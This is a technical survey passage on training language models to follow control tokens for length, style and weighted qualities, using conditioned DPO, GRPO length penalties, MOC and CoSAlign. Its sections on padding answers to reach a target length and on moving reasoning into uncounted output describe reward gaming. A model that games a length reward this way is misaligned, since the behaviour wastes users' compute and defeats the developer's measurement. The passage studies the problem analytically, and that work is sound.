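The loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the matching answer by 10 and that of the mismatching answer by 30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127, the same as if the matching answer's log-probability had risen by 10 and the mismatching answer's had fallen by 10. But the matching answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before, and its lost probability has gone to answers that appear in no pair. A conditioned model with this fault could rank every test pair correctly and still generate answers that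 match neither token, so a developer has to read its output to check.

Wang, Lu and colleagues observed this fault when they trained a model on ordinary pairs alone. The average implicit reward of the rejected answers had fallen to −8.83 by step 60, and the preferred answers' average was also negative by step 100. The average length of the model's answers on IFBench grew from 1,584 tokens to 5,920. When they included the reversed pairs, the preferred answers kept a positive reward and the average length was 2,565 tokens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues likewise found that ordinary DPO substantially lowered the probability of good rejected answers (those scoring above 5), while training on their relabelled data lowered it only slightly.

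Reversed pairs probably help because the answer that loses under one token wins under another, and raising its probability under the second token also raises it somewhat under the first, through the shared parameters. They don't guarantee that the matching answer stays likely, since all four probabilities in a reversed pair can fall while both margins grow. A more direct remedy is to add the supervised loss on the matching answer, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,c)$, which rises when that answer becomes less likely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues proved that a version of their method with a supervised term of this kind converges on the best policy.

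### Weights and fresh answers

Early work on DPO with several qualities used no control token. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) produced a set of models for different weightings of the qualities, using a third of the computation that reinforcement learning needed. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) instead trains one model on prompts that open with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The reward for an answer is the sum of its scores, weighted by those percentages.

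With weights, as with target values, a pair's ranking flips at a threshold. If one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and another scores 4 and 5, the first wins only when helpfulness has a weight above 0.75. The model can't learn to distinguish weights of 0.2 and 0.7 from this pair, because the second answer wins at both. A dataset needs pairs with many different thresholds, and a fixed collection of answers may not contain them.

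Online training avoids relying on a fixed collection of pairs. The developer draws a set of weights, samples two answers from the current policy, ranks them by the weighted sum, updates the model and samples again, so the pairs reflect what the model currently writes. But DPO still uses only the order, so weighted sums of 4.0 and 3.9 produce the same label as 4.0 and 1.0. As the policy improves, its two samples will often have close scores, and small errors in the reward model will decide more of the rankings. Reinforcement learning can also use the size of the gap.

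## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for missing the requested target

Reinforcement learning can penalize an answer in proportion to how far it misses the requested target. An answer that runs 2,000 tokens over a requested length loses much more reward than one that runs 50 tokens over. The model also trains on answers it has just written, so nobody has to collect examples for every possible target.

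### One training step

The length-control methods below mostly use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a question $x$ and a control token $c$, such as a requested length.
2. Have the current policy write a group of $G$ answers to the prompt that contains both.
3. Score each answer against that token, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
4. Subtract the group's average reward from each one. The result, $A_i$, is the answer's advantage. (The usual version also divides by the group's standard deviation.)
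5. Adjust the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

*L1* has a simple reward for step 3. Aggarwal and Welleck give 1 point for a correct final answer and subtract a penalty for the distance between the requested length $n_c$ and the actual length $n_y$:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n_c - n_y|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003$$

Suppose the prompt requests 1,000 tokens and the group contains the four answers below. The last two columns show how the same answers would have scored if the prompt had requested 2,500.

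| Answer | Reward, target 1,000 | Advantage | Reward, target 2,500 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.00 | −0.31 | −0.45 | −0.69 |
| Wrong, 2,500 tokens | −0.45 | −0.76 | 0.00 | −0.24 |

Both targets favour the correct answers, but each ranks a different one first.

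The average in step 4 is a baseline, so each target needs its own. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 10% of the time in 500 tokens and 75% of the time in 3,000. It writes four answers for each target, all exactly as long as requested. All four short answers are wrong, which happens about two times in three, and three of the four long ones are right. If each target has its own group, the short answers all equal their average of 0 and don't affect the update. If all eight answers share a group, the average is 0.375 and every short answer has an advantage of −0.375. The update then makes 500-token answers less likely when the prompt requests 500 tokens, even though they had the right length and none of the sampled short answers was better. Such errors average out only over many steps. Aggarwal and Welleck avoid this by drawing one target for each problem, so that every answer in a group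 has the same target.

For step 5, let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Token $t$ of answer $i$ then contributes

$$v_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_i\,\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i\,\max(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

GRPO averages these contributions over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each answer, then over the $G$ answers, and maximises the result. The cap stops rewarding an increase in a good token's probability once it exceeds a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, which keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. A KL penalty can be added, as in ordinary RLHF.

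Dividing by $|y_i|$ weakens the push against each token of a long wrong answer, which is the kind of answer a length penalty is meant to discourage. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6, each of its tokens gets a push of −0.0006 when the answer has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00015 when it has 4,000. Two larger models discussed below, INTELLECT-2 and HyperCLOVA X THINK, were both trained with other ways of averaging in place of this division.

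### The price of a token

Aggarwal and Welleck started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it for 700 steps on 40,000 mathematics problems. The data contain only final answers, so the model had to learn on its own how to reason at each length. They sampled the target lengths uniformly between 100 and 4,000 tokens.

With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 earns 0. A correct answer can earn less than a wrong one only if it misses the target by more than $1/0.0003$, or about 3,333 tokens. Training limited the model to a context of about 4,000 tokens, so a miss that large was possible only for targets near the ends of the range. In nearly every group, therefore, any correct answer earned more than any wrong one.

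The length penalty can reduce accuracy, because the model has to choose how long to think before its answer is graded. Suppose it has a 20% chance of solving a problem at the requested length and a 40% chance with 1,000 more tokens. Stopping at the requested length gives an expected reward of 0.2. Continuing gives $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$ after the length penalty, so the reward favours stopping even though continuing would solve more problems.

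The factor $\alpha$ therefore sets how much an overrun must improve the chance of a correct answer to be worthwhile. At 0.0003, an overrun of 100 tokens must raise that chance by more than 3 percentage points. Halving $\alpha$ would change the decision in the example, because continuing would then earn 0.25. If $\alpha$ is small, the model ignores the target on hard problems, and if it is large, the model stops early on problems it could have solved. Aggarwal and Welleck did not tune the value extensively.

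The penalty also measures the miss in tokens, while users may care about the percentage. An 18% miss reduces the reward by about 0.03 when the target is 512 tokens and by 0.19 when it is 3,600. The reward therefore gives a stronger incentive for proportional accuracy at long targets than at short ones.

### A limit in place of a target

Many users would be happy with a shorter answer than they requested, as long as it is right. A penalty for overruns alone would be $\alpha\max(0,\, n_y - n_c)$, which is zero for any answer within the limit. L1-Max, the second version of Aggarwal and Welleck's model, goes further and pays more for shorter answers:

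$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_c - n_y) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

They trained it for 120 more steps, starting from the exact version. If $\alpha$ keeps its value of 0.0003, the two rewards compare as follows for a target of 1,000:

| Length | Exact, correct | Exact, wrong | Max, correct | Max, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
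| 2,000 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0 |

The limit is soft, so a correct answer slightly over it still earns more reward than a wrong one. The reward also falls gradually, so GRPO has differences in reward to learn from.

Because L1-Max multiplies the two parts, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, and extra tokens lower the reward only when the answer is right. If the model almost always solves a problem, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by nearly 0.03 on average. If it succeeds one time in ten, they lower it by 0.003. The reward therefore lets the model think longer about hard problems, and Aggarwal and Welleck report that it adjusts its length to the difficulty. L1-Max often did better than the exact version with as few as half the tokens.

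### Results on mathematics

Both versions gained a roughly constant amount of accuracy each time the requested length doubled. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, they scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same starting model did when a program cut off or prolonged its reasoning.

A fairer way to measure how much length control reduces accuracy is to compare against the same model trained with the same context limit but no length targets. The exact version scored about 1 percentage point below this baseline on average, and L1-Max matched the baseline. The gap was mostly on AIME, a hard competition where long answers help. On the 2025 exam, released after the models were trained, the baseline scored 25.4%, the exact version 22.5% and L1-Max 21.5%. The exam has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to about one problem.

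L1-Max also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o when their answers had similar lengths, averaging 47.8% against 45.6% on four benchmarks. The exact version scored 42.2%. GPT-4o is a general model from 2024 that doesn't write out long reasoning, so this comparison mainly shows how well a small specialist model can use a few hundred tokens.

The length error on mathematics was about 3% by one measure and 18% by another. The 3% compares the average length of all answers with the target, so long and short answers cancel out. If half the answers were 20% too long and half 20% too short, this error would be zero. The 18% is a root-mean-square error, which counts each miss whatever its direction. For a request of 1,000 tokens, it corresponds to a typical miss of about 180, and a developer who needs to predict the cost of a single answer should use this figure. (Both errors were larger on subjects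 outside mathematics.)

A miss of 180 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.05, so greater precision adds little reward. Another 500 training steps nevertheless reduced the root-mean-square error to 10%. Accuracy fell slightly at long targets, probably because the model had become less likely to exceed the limit on a hard problem. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest letting users choose how strictly the model follows the requested length.

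### Padding to the target

The length penalty counts tokens and doesn't measure what they contribute. If a problem needs 300 tokens and the prompt requests 3,000, a correct 300-token answer earns 0.19 from the exact reward, while the same answer with 2,700 tokens of filler earns 1. The filler could restate the problem, redo a check, or repeat earlier text.

In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied small models that had learned to imitate long reasoning, without any length target. One answer contained the word "wait" 577 times and repeated a paragraph 180 times before the model ran out of space. A penalty for missing a long target would shrink with each repeated paragraph as the answer approached the target length.

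Some of L1's extra tokens clearly help it answer correctly. The exact version scored 12.3% on the 2025 AIME when the prompt requested 1,024 tokens, well below its 22.5% in the main comparison. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones. In one example, the model had to find the largest real part of a complex expression. With 512 tokens, it miscalculated 104,976 + 186,624 as 391,600 and gave a wrong answer of 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it got the sum right and found the correct answer, 540.

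Counting checking words can't distinguish a real check from an imitation of one. On easy problems, the model gains nothing from extra length, and Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that L1-Exact may waste tokens on them. One way to test for padding would be to delete part of the reasoning and see whether the model still reaches the same answer. A limit like L1-Max's removes most of the incentive to pad, since filler lowers the reward.

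A model can also meet a short target by moving text to a part of the output that isn't counted. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues used a program to cut off the thinking at 500 tokens, the whole output was often about 2,000 tokens or longer, because the model continued its working in the final solution. These outputs were longer than those with a 1,000-token limit. A penalty on the thinking alone would reward this shift. L1's penalty applies to the whole output, and the ratio of thinking to solution stayed fairly stable across lengths.

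Even without padding, a longer answer can be less accurate. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models with length penalties of different strengths. The penalties don't include a requested length, so each version settles at its own typical length. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On the 2024 AIME, the best version of one 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

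Nohara and colleagues attribute this to greater variation among longer answers. As length increases, the model's most common answer to a problem is right more often, but individual answers differ from it more. A length that helps a user who takes a majority vote over many answers could therefore reduce accuracy for someone who reads only one. If the same pattern holds within a single model that follows requested lengths, a very long target may lower accuracy as well as waste tokens. They compared separately trained models, so their results don't establish that it does.

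### Larger models

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, applied L1's exact penalty to a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks, using computers contributed by outside participants around the world. Each step used 16 answers to each of 256 prompts. They replaced the continuous range of target lengths with a few fixed values, to make them easier to learn. One run used targets of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the main run used 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000.

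The model did not learn to keep to the requested lengths. The length penalty fell during training, but far more slowly than in trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the runs ended before it levelled off. With the 10,000-token request in the prompt, the main model scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, up from 66.1% for the model it started from, but its score on a test of instruction following fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues evaluated only this longest target because the penalty had changed so little, so they do not report how accuracy varies with requested length.

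They don't know why the lengths were so hard to learn, and suggest that a larger $\alpha$ might have helped. They kept it at 0.0003, which is small but still produces a large penalty for answers this long. An answer of 10,000 tokens loses 2.4 points when the target is 2,000, more than twice the reward for being correct.

The comparison within groups may be part of the explanation. If all 16 answers to a 2,000-token request have between 9,000 and 10,000 tokens, each loses between 2.1 and 2.4 points, but subtracting the group's average removes most of this shared loss. A correct answer of 10,000 tokens scores −1.4 and a wrong one of 9,000 scores −2.1, so the update favours the longer answer. The model can learn a shorter length only from the variation among its answers, however far they all are from the target. A larger $\alpha$ would give differences in length more weight relative to correctness.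 Starting with examples of roughly the right length might work better.

Jaghouar and colleagues also trained more cautiously than Aggarwal and Welleck did for L1. They tightly limited the size of each update because larger models were less stable in training, and their learning rate was less than a third of L1's. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from model size and how much from these settings.

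*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes a different schedule, in which NAVER Cloud first used rewards for correct answers to train the model to reason, and then added a separate stage to control the length of its reasoning. The length stage used L1's exact penalty for about 300 steps and the L1-Max reward for about 100. The prompt included the instruction "Think for maximum N tokens", with N drawn from five values.

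The prompt sets a maximum length, but the first reward's exact penalty also lowers the score of answers well below it. With L1's $\alpha$, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens to a prompt with the highest limit, 16,384, would receive a reward of about −3.6. The model learns to respond to the number under the exact penalty, then learns to treat it as a limit under the later reward. It is unclear whether 100 steps with the later reward are enough.

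The main text of *HyperCLOVA X THINK* reports competitive scores on Korean benchmarks but not how closely the answers followed the five limits. The benchmark runs capped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens, so they could not test the two highest limits. RLHF followed the length stage, and the paper mentions no length reward for RLHF. NAVER Cloud had found that RLHF slightly weakened the model's reasoning unless training kept rewarding correct answers, and length control could weaken in the same way.

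### Switches for thinking and effort

In TLDR, a method by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, the prompt selects one of several penalty levels, for short, medium or long reasoning, instead of a target number of tokens. The control token sets the penalty for each token and leaves the length to the model. A hard problem can still get a fairly long answer under "short" if the extra reasoning gains more reward than the penalty takes away. With a target, the same problem would have to fit into the same length as an easy one.

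That flexibility suits a user who wants answers no longer than necessary, but it makes their length harder to predict. TLDR cut the length of answers by about half compared with the model before reinforcement learning, with little or no loss of accuracy. Zhang, Huang and colleagues say it performed about as well as L1 under a maximum length, although they started from a weaker model.

The simplest switch turns reasoning on or off, which HyperCLOVA X THINK does through the conversation format. In reasoning mode, a marker opens a separate section for the model's thinking before the answer. In the other mode, the model answers immediately. The model first learned both formats from supervised examples, and the later RLHF stage included prompts of both kinds. The preference reward scored only the final answer, so the model could reason in whatever way helped it answer.

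This switch can have a large effect. NAVER Cloud built an experimental image-reading version of the model and tested it on 206 science and mathematics questions from the Korean university entrance exam. It scored 46.4% with reasoning mode on and 21.7% with it off. However, a developer can't tell from these scores whether the model can stop at an intermediate level of effort.

### Weights that also act as targets

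Length is a single quantity that a program can count. In Multi-Objective Control (MOC), He and colleagues apply a penalty to several learned rewards at once. The prompt gives each quality $k$ a weight $w_k$, and the objective combines a weighted reward with a penalty for distance from the weights:

$$(1-a)\sum_k w_k J_k \;-\; a\,\max\!\big(\mathrm{MSE}(\bar R, w) - \phi,\; 0\big)$$

$J_k$ is the usual RLHF objective for quality $k$, $\bar R$ is the list of average rewards, MSE is the mean squared difference between those averages and the weights, and $\phi$ is the largest difference that goes unpenalised. The factor $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much each of the two parts counts.

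MOC recalculates $a$ at every step. Each part of the objective has a direction of parameter change that would improve it, and the algorithm finds the shortest mixture of the two directions. If the directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the shortest mixture is 80% of the first and 20% of the second, or $(0.8, 0.4)$, and a small step that way improves both parts equally. If the directions are exactly opposed, the shortest mixture is zero, and no step would improve both parts.

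Calculating both directions in full would take too much computation for a language model. He and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound that needs only the advantages, which PPO already estimates. The guarantee that both parts improve holds for the exact calculation but not strictly for the bound. The bound takes much less computation, and together with a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, it let them fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on a single graphics card.

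Comparing a reward with a weight seems odd, since a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that anyone wants a reward of 0.5. He et al. rescale the rewards to have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the penalty were the whole objective, equal weights would pull the rewards for both qualities towards 0.5, which is one standard deviation below average. Yang et al. translate weights directly into levels, which has a similar flaw.

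The weighted reward counteracts this. While the penalty applies, the weighted part pushes quality $k$ up with a strength of $(1-a)w_k$, and the penalty adds $a(w_k - \bar R_k)$. The total is $w_k - a\bar R_k$, which is zero when

$$\bar R_k = \frac{w_k}{a}$$

So the weights set the ratio between the rewards, and $a$ sets their size. With $a = 0.5$, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would balance at rewards of 1.6 and 0.4, which are 1.2 standard deviations above and below average. Equal weights would balance at 1 and 1, which is average on both. As $a$ gets smaller, both balance points rise, perhaps beyond what the model can reach, and the objective approaches an ordinary weighted sum. The weights therefore act more like a requested ratio than a requested level. The average also changes, because He and colleagues calculate it from the rewards seen during training.

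Experiments on two pairs of qualities compared MOC with Rewards-in-Context (labelled imitation), rewarded soups (merged models) and conventional RLHF (one model per weighting). The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the balance of rewards always shifts in the same order as the weights. Hypervolume measures the range of reward combinations that a method's results match or beat, so a larger value is better.

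| Method | Rank correlation, humour and helpfulness | Rank correlation, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Labelled imitation | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Merged models | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| One model per weighting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |

MOC follows the order of the weights better than labelled imitation, but it ties with the merged models on one pair of qualities and with separate models on both. Its advantage is clearer in the rewards themselves, where its hypervolume is about twice any alternative's for humour and helpfulness, though only about 10% larger for harmlessness and helpfulness. MOC covered eleven weightings and the separate models only five, so MOC had more chances to extend its range. All these scores come from reward models,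 and He and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements would be stronger evidence.

A rank correlation can also be perfect when the rewards are far from their weights. A model that became very slightly funnier and slightly less helpful each time the humour weight rose would score 1.00. The results therefore support using the weights to move the model along a scale, but they aren't evidence that the model reaches a requested value. He and colleagues report that moving the model this way also worked for weights absent from training.

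Recalculating $a$ saves the developer from choosing the size of the penalty, but it also removes a useful control. L1's fixed factor makes a 100-token miss count as much as 3 percentage points of accuracy, and a developer who disagrees with that trade-off can change it. MOC has no fixed trade-off because its emphasis on matching the weights can change from one step to the next.

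## How well the control carries over to new tasks, values and combinations

Training covers a limited set of questions and control tokens, and users will write prompts outside that set. A prompt can differ from the training data in four ways, and each needs its own test. Take a model that has learned from mathematics problems to follow requests for a length and for a formal or casual style:

1. New questions keep the tokens and change the subject, for example to history.
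2. New target values change the number. If training used 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, a request for 2,000 lies between them and a request for 6,000 lies outside.
3. New combinations put tokens together that never shared a prompt in training, such as a short length and a casual style.
4. New wordings ask for the same thing differently, for example "about two pages" in place of "Think for 1,000 tokens".

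A high average reward in training doesn't show whether the control carries over to new tasks, values or combinations, because very different policies can earn it. Suppose every training question contains equations and every prompt requests either 1,000 or 3,000 tokens. One policy matches any requested length. A second has only a short style and a long style, and uses one of them whatever the request. A third matches the requested length only when the question contains equations. All three earn the same reward, and the developer can tell them apart only by testing other prompts. A request for 2,000 tokens would identify the second policy, and a history question without equations would identify the third.

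Even on familiar prompts, a model can earn good rewards while following the requested weights poorly. He et al. retrained a 7-billion-parameter version of MOC without the penalty for distance from the requested weights, leaving only the weighted reward. Its hypervolume was 6.3, compared with 10.9 for the full method and 1.9 for the penalty alone, so it still found fairly good trade-offs. But the rank correlation between weights and results fell from 0.96 to 0.56.

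### New questions

L1 learned to follow requested lengths on mathematics alone. Aggarwal and Welleck then tested it on general reasoning (graduate-level science questions and the American law school admission test) and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They also tested a version with 500 more training steps. Misses can cancel out in the average error but not in the root-mean-square error:

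| Questions | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average, 500 more steps | Root-mean-square, 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3% | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| General reasoning | 21% | 31% | 11% | 17% |
| General knowledge | 41% | 43% | 24% | 33% |

On mathematics, the answers scatter around the target. On MMLU, the two errors are nearly equal, so most answers miss in the same direction by a similar amount. The largest errors occur at the longest requested lengths. Aggarwal and Welleck think the extra reasoning is mostly unnecessary there, so the answers are probably shorter than requested.

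The length token still had an effect on unfamiliar subjects. Accuracy on the reasoning tests rose steadily with length, and L1 matched the same model trained without length targets when both used similar numbers of tokens. On MMLU the relation was looser, with length accounting for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy. Users can therefore use the length token to get more or less reasoning on these subjects, but developers can't rely on the requested length to predict the cost of an answer.

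A token's effect can also carry over too strongly. Guo and colleagues ran their model on three benchmarks, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with one token set to its top level. Each row below except the composite is a separate run. Curry-DPO is a variant of DPO that trains on qualities in separate rounds.

| Model and token | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
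| Helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Composite, best token for each benchmark | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |
| Ordinary DPO, no token | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO, no token | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |

Prompting for harmlessness 5 gives the best result on prompts designed to get round the safeguards, but it lowers helpfulness on ordinary questions by three points and honesty by more than two. Prompting for helpfulness 5 makes the model less safe than a model trained with ordinary DPO.

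Guo and colleagues' headline average of 7.69 is a composite result, obtained by choosing the token to suit each benchmark. The best single token, Honesty 5, averages 6.71, the same as Curry-DPO without any token. They acknowledge that a single token can't balance the trade-offs across different scenarios.

The composite would be a fair estimate for a product that always classifies questions correctly. A product that sometimes makes mistakes would do worse. If it misclassified one ordinary question in ten as risky and switched to Harmlessness 5, helpfulness would average $0.9 \times 7.11 + 0.1 \times 4.09 = 6.81$, slightly below Curry-DPO's 6.90. Requesting level 5 for all three qualities in every prompt would remove the need to classify questions, but the comparison does not include that combination.

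### New target values

The clearest evidence on new values comes from an experiment that changed only the range of values. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on constraints that a program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. In one version, the training prompts set the maximum between 20 and 40 sentences and the test prompts set it between 1 and 20. With such separate ranges for all the constraints, the model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the exact test range, and often better. This gives developers good reason to train on a somewhat wider range of values than they expect users to request.

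He and colleagues tested MOC, which had been trained on weights in steps of 0.1, on values between those steps. They drew four groups of new weightings, such as 0.37 and 0.63, for each of two pairs of qualities. MOC's rewards followed the order of the weights perfectly in all eight tests, while the rank correlation for Rewards-in-Context, the labelled-imitation method, ranged from 0.6 to 1. These figures would fit groups of five weightings, in which one swapped pair lowers the correlation by 0.2. A model that ignored the weights would order five results correctly about once in 120 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for eight perfect scores.

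The test was easy, though. Training included both extremes, where one quality has all the weight, so every possible new pair of weights lies between trained ones. No new weight was more than 0.05 from a trained one. He and colleagues say that they were testing interpolation. A harder test would leave weights above 0.7 out of training and then request 0.9.

### New combinations

A model may follow two tokens separately but fail when they appear together, because it was never trained on both at once. Pyatkin and colleagues put up to six constraints in each training prompt and kept a list of contradictory pairs to avoid. Training with several constraints improved results even on tests with only two or three per prompt. This supports training on combinations, although the experiment didn't hold out a particular combination for testing.

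He and colleagues also tried MOC with three qualities at once: harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They used eleven sets of weights, ranging from all the weight on one quality to an equal split. The correlation between a quality's weight and its reward was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. The average was 0.66, compared with 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

MOC's control scored 1 with two qualities and 0.66 with three, but these figures measure different things, so they don't show that adding a third quality weakened control. He and colleagues ranked the balance between the rewards when there were two qualities, and ranked each reward separately when there were three. With three, each reward also depends on how the remaining weight is divided between the other two qualities. For example, a helpfulness weight of 0.2 may produce a different result when humour has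 a weight of 0.6 than when harmlessness does. Perfect control on the first measure therefore doesn't guarantee a correlation of 1 on the second.

*Multi-Objective Peptide Design via Token-Aligned Preference Optimization* (2025) applies conditioned preference pairs to peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A drug candidate must meet several biochemical constraints that often conflict, so useful requests tend to combine properties. The study trained a protein language model on pairs of sequences, with a control token for each property, and reports that control extended to new combinations of properties. Its case study was antimicrobial peptides. This is encouraging for combinations in general, but it is weak evidence about helpfulness and humour, which are much harder to define than a biochemical property.

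### New rules and new wordings

Written rules allow a broader test because they can mention things that training never covered. Zhang and colleagues developed CoSAlign, a method for training models to follow safety rules. They left three kinds of risk (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of the training data and tested the model on 3,200 prompts under eight rules, three of which depended on those risks.

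Their measure, the CoSA-Score, is the average of each answer's helpfulness multiplied by +1 if the answer obeys the rule and by −1 if it doesn't. The table gives the score and the share of answers that were helpful but broke the rule. The starting model is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in every row except the filter row.

| Method | Score, seen rules | Score, unseen rules | Broke the rule, seen | Broke the rule, unseen |
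|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt, no training | 0.182 | 0.091 | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Rule and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 0.141 | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Another Llama version with a GPT-4o filter | 0.306 | 0.230 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CoSAlign, supervised stage only | 0.238 | 0.189 | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| CoSAlign, both stages | 0.408 | 0.293 | 5.2% | 8.0% |

The filter replaces every rule-breaking answer with a refusal. It identifies those answers with the same model that judges the final answers, which is why it scores zero for rule-breaking. CoSAlign still scores higher overall because it gives more helpful answers within the rules.

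CoSAlign's score falls by 28% on the unseen rules, but the untrained model's score falls by half, so much of the drop probably comes from harder prompts. A better measure of transfer is the gain over the untrained model. It is 0.226 on seen rules and 0.202 on unseen ones, so about 90% of the benefit carried over. (Compared with five examples in the prompt, the figure is 80%.)

Among CoSAlign's helpful answers, 9% broke the rule when the rule was familiar and 16% when it was new. The shares for the untrained model were 8% and 16%, so training doesn't seem to have increased the proportion of helpful answers that break new rules. But it did make the model helpful far more often, so a user would see more violations in total.

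The rules in this test came from templates, as the training rules did. For a test of new wordings, two professionals who specialize in attacking AI systems drafted realistic scenarios, which became five detailed rules with 40 prompts each, including the rules for the publisher and the game studio. CoSAlign scored 0.597 with human judges, who rated 77% of its answers helpful and within the rule and 8% helpful but in violation. A different Llama version with five examples in its prompt scored 0.363, or 0.580 when people filtered out its violations.

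These results suggest that the model learned more than the phrasing of ten templates. They can't be compared directly with the 0.293 above, because the prompts were less risky. The five new rules are also a small sample of possible wordings, and they differ from the templates in content as well as phrasing. A cleaner test would restate one rule in several ways and check that the answers stay the same. Both models had particular trouble with prompts that were only partly acceptable, where a good answer has to fulfil one half of the request and decline the other, though the test has only 21 of these.

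Pyatkin and colleagues found a larger gap for constraints on form. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 54 types of constraint, including all 25 from an older test called IFEval. The model then scored 92.2% on IFEval and 44.6% on IFBench, which uses 58 other types. Before this training, it scored 81.1% and 25.5%, so training narrowed the gap by helping more on the new types.

The trained model's IFBench scores also varied widely by type of constraint. It scored 64% on the new formatting constraints and 37% on those about sentences.

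Pyatkin and colleagues also tried leaving whole categories of constraints out of training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out format or letter-case constraints had little effect. This may be partly because the starting model already scored 94% on format but only 69% on length.

### Missed targets and side effects

A model can hit the requested target but also change something else. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured these unrequested changes separately from misses of the target. They asked models to rewrite texts, then scored the originals and the rewrites from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The original text, the requested text and the model's text are then three points in a four-dimensional space.

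Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5. The user requests a difficulty of 0.7 and no other change, and the model produces 0.6 and 0.7. The total error is the distance between request and result:

$$\sqrt{(0.7-0.6)^2 + (0.5-0.7)^2} \approx 0.22$$

Chang and colleagues split the error into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction divided by the size of the requested change, here $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. Orthogonality is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved, here $0.2/0.36 = 0.55$. The unrequested change is the larger fault in this example, but a test that measured only difficulty would miss it.

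People often ask for a text that is more formal and longer, but seldom for one that is more formal and shorter, so a benchmark built from real conversations would mostly contain the first kind of request. Chang and colleagues instead sampled requests evenly, with 32 for each of 64 texts.

Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had a median total error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, so a typical rewrite changed the text in a direction about 46 degrees off the requested one. Larger models came closer to the target, but their side effects stayed high. Some of the misses may be due to vague requests, since the prompts used words such as "slightly" and "much" rather than numbers. The models date from 2025 or earlier and had no special training for the task, so newer ones may do better.

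Changing the prompt, for example by telling the model to leave everything else alone, didn't solve the problem. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one worked, but it took a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, penalizing the squared distance from the request. This training covered only difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. On new texts, the model did about as well as choosing the best of 128 attempts, but some side effects remained.

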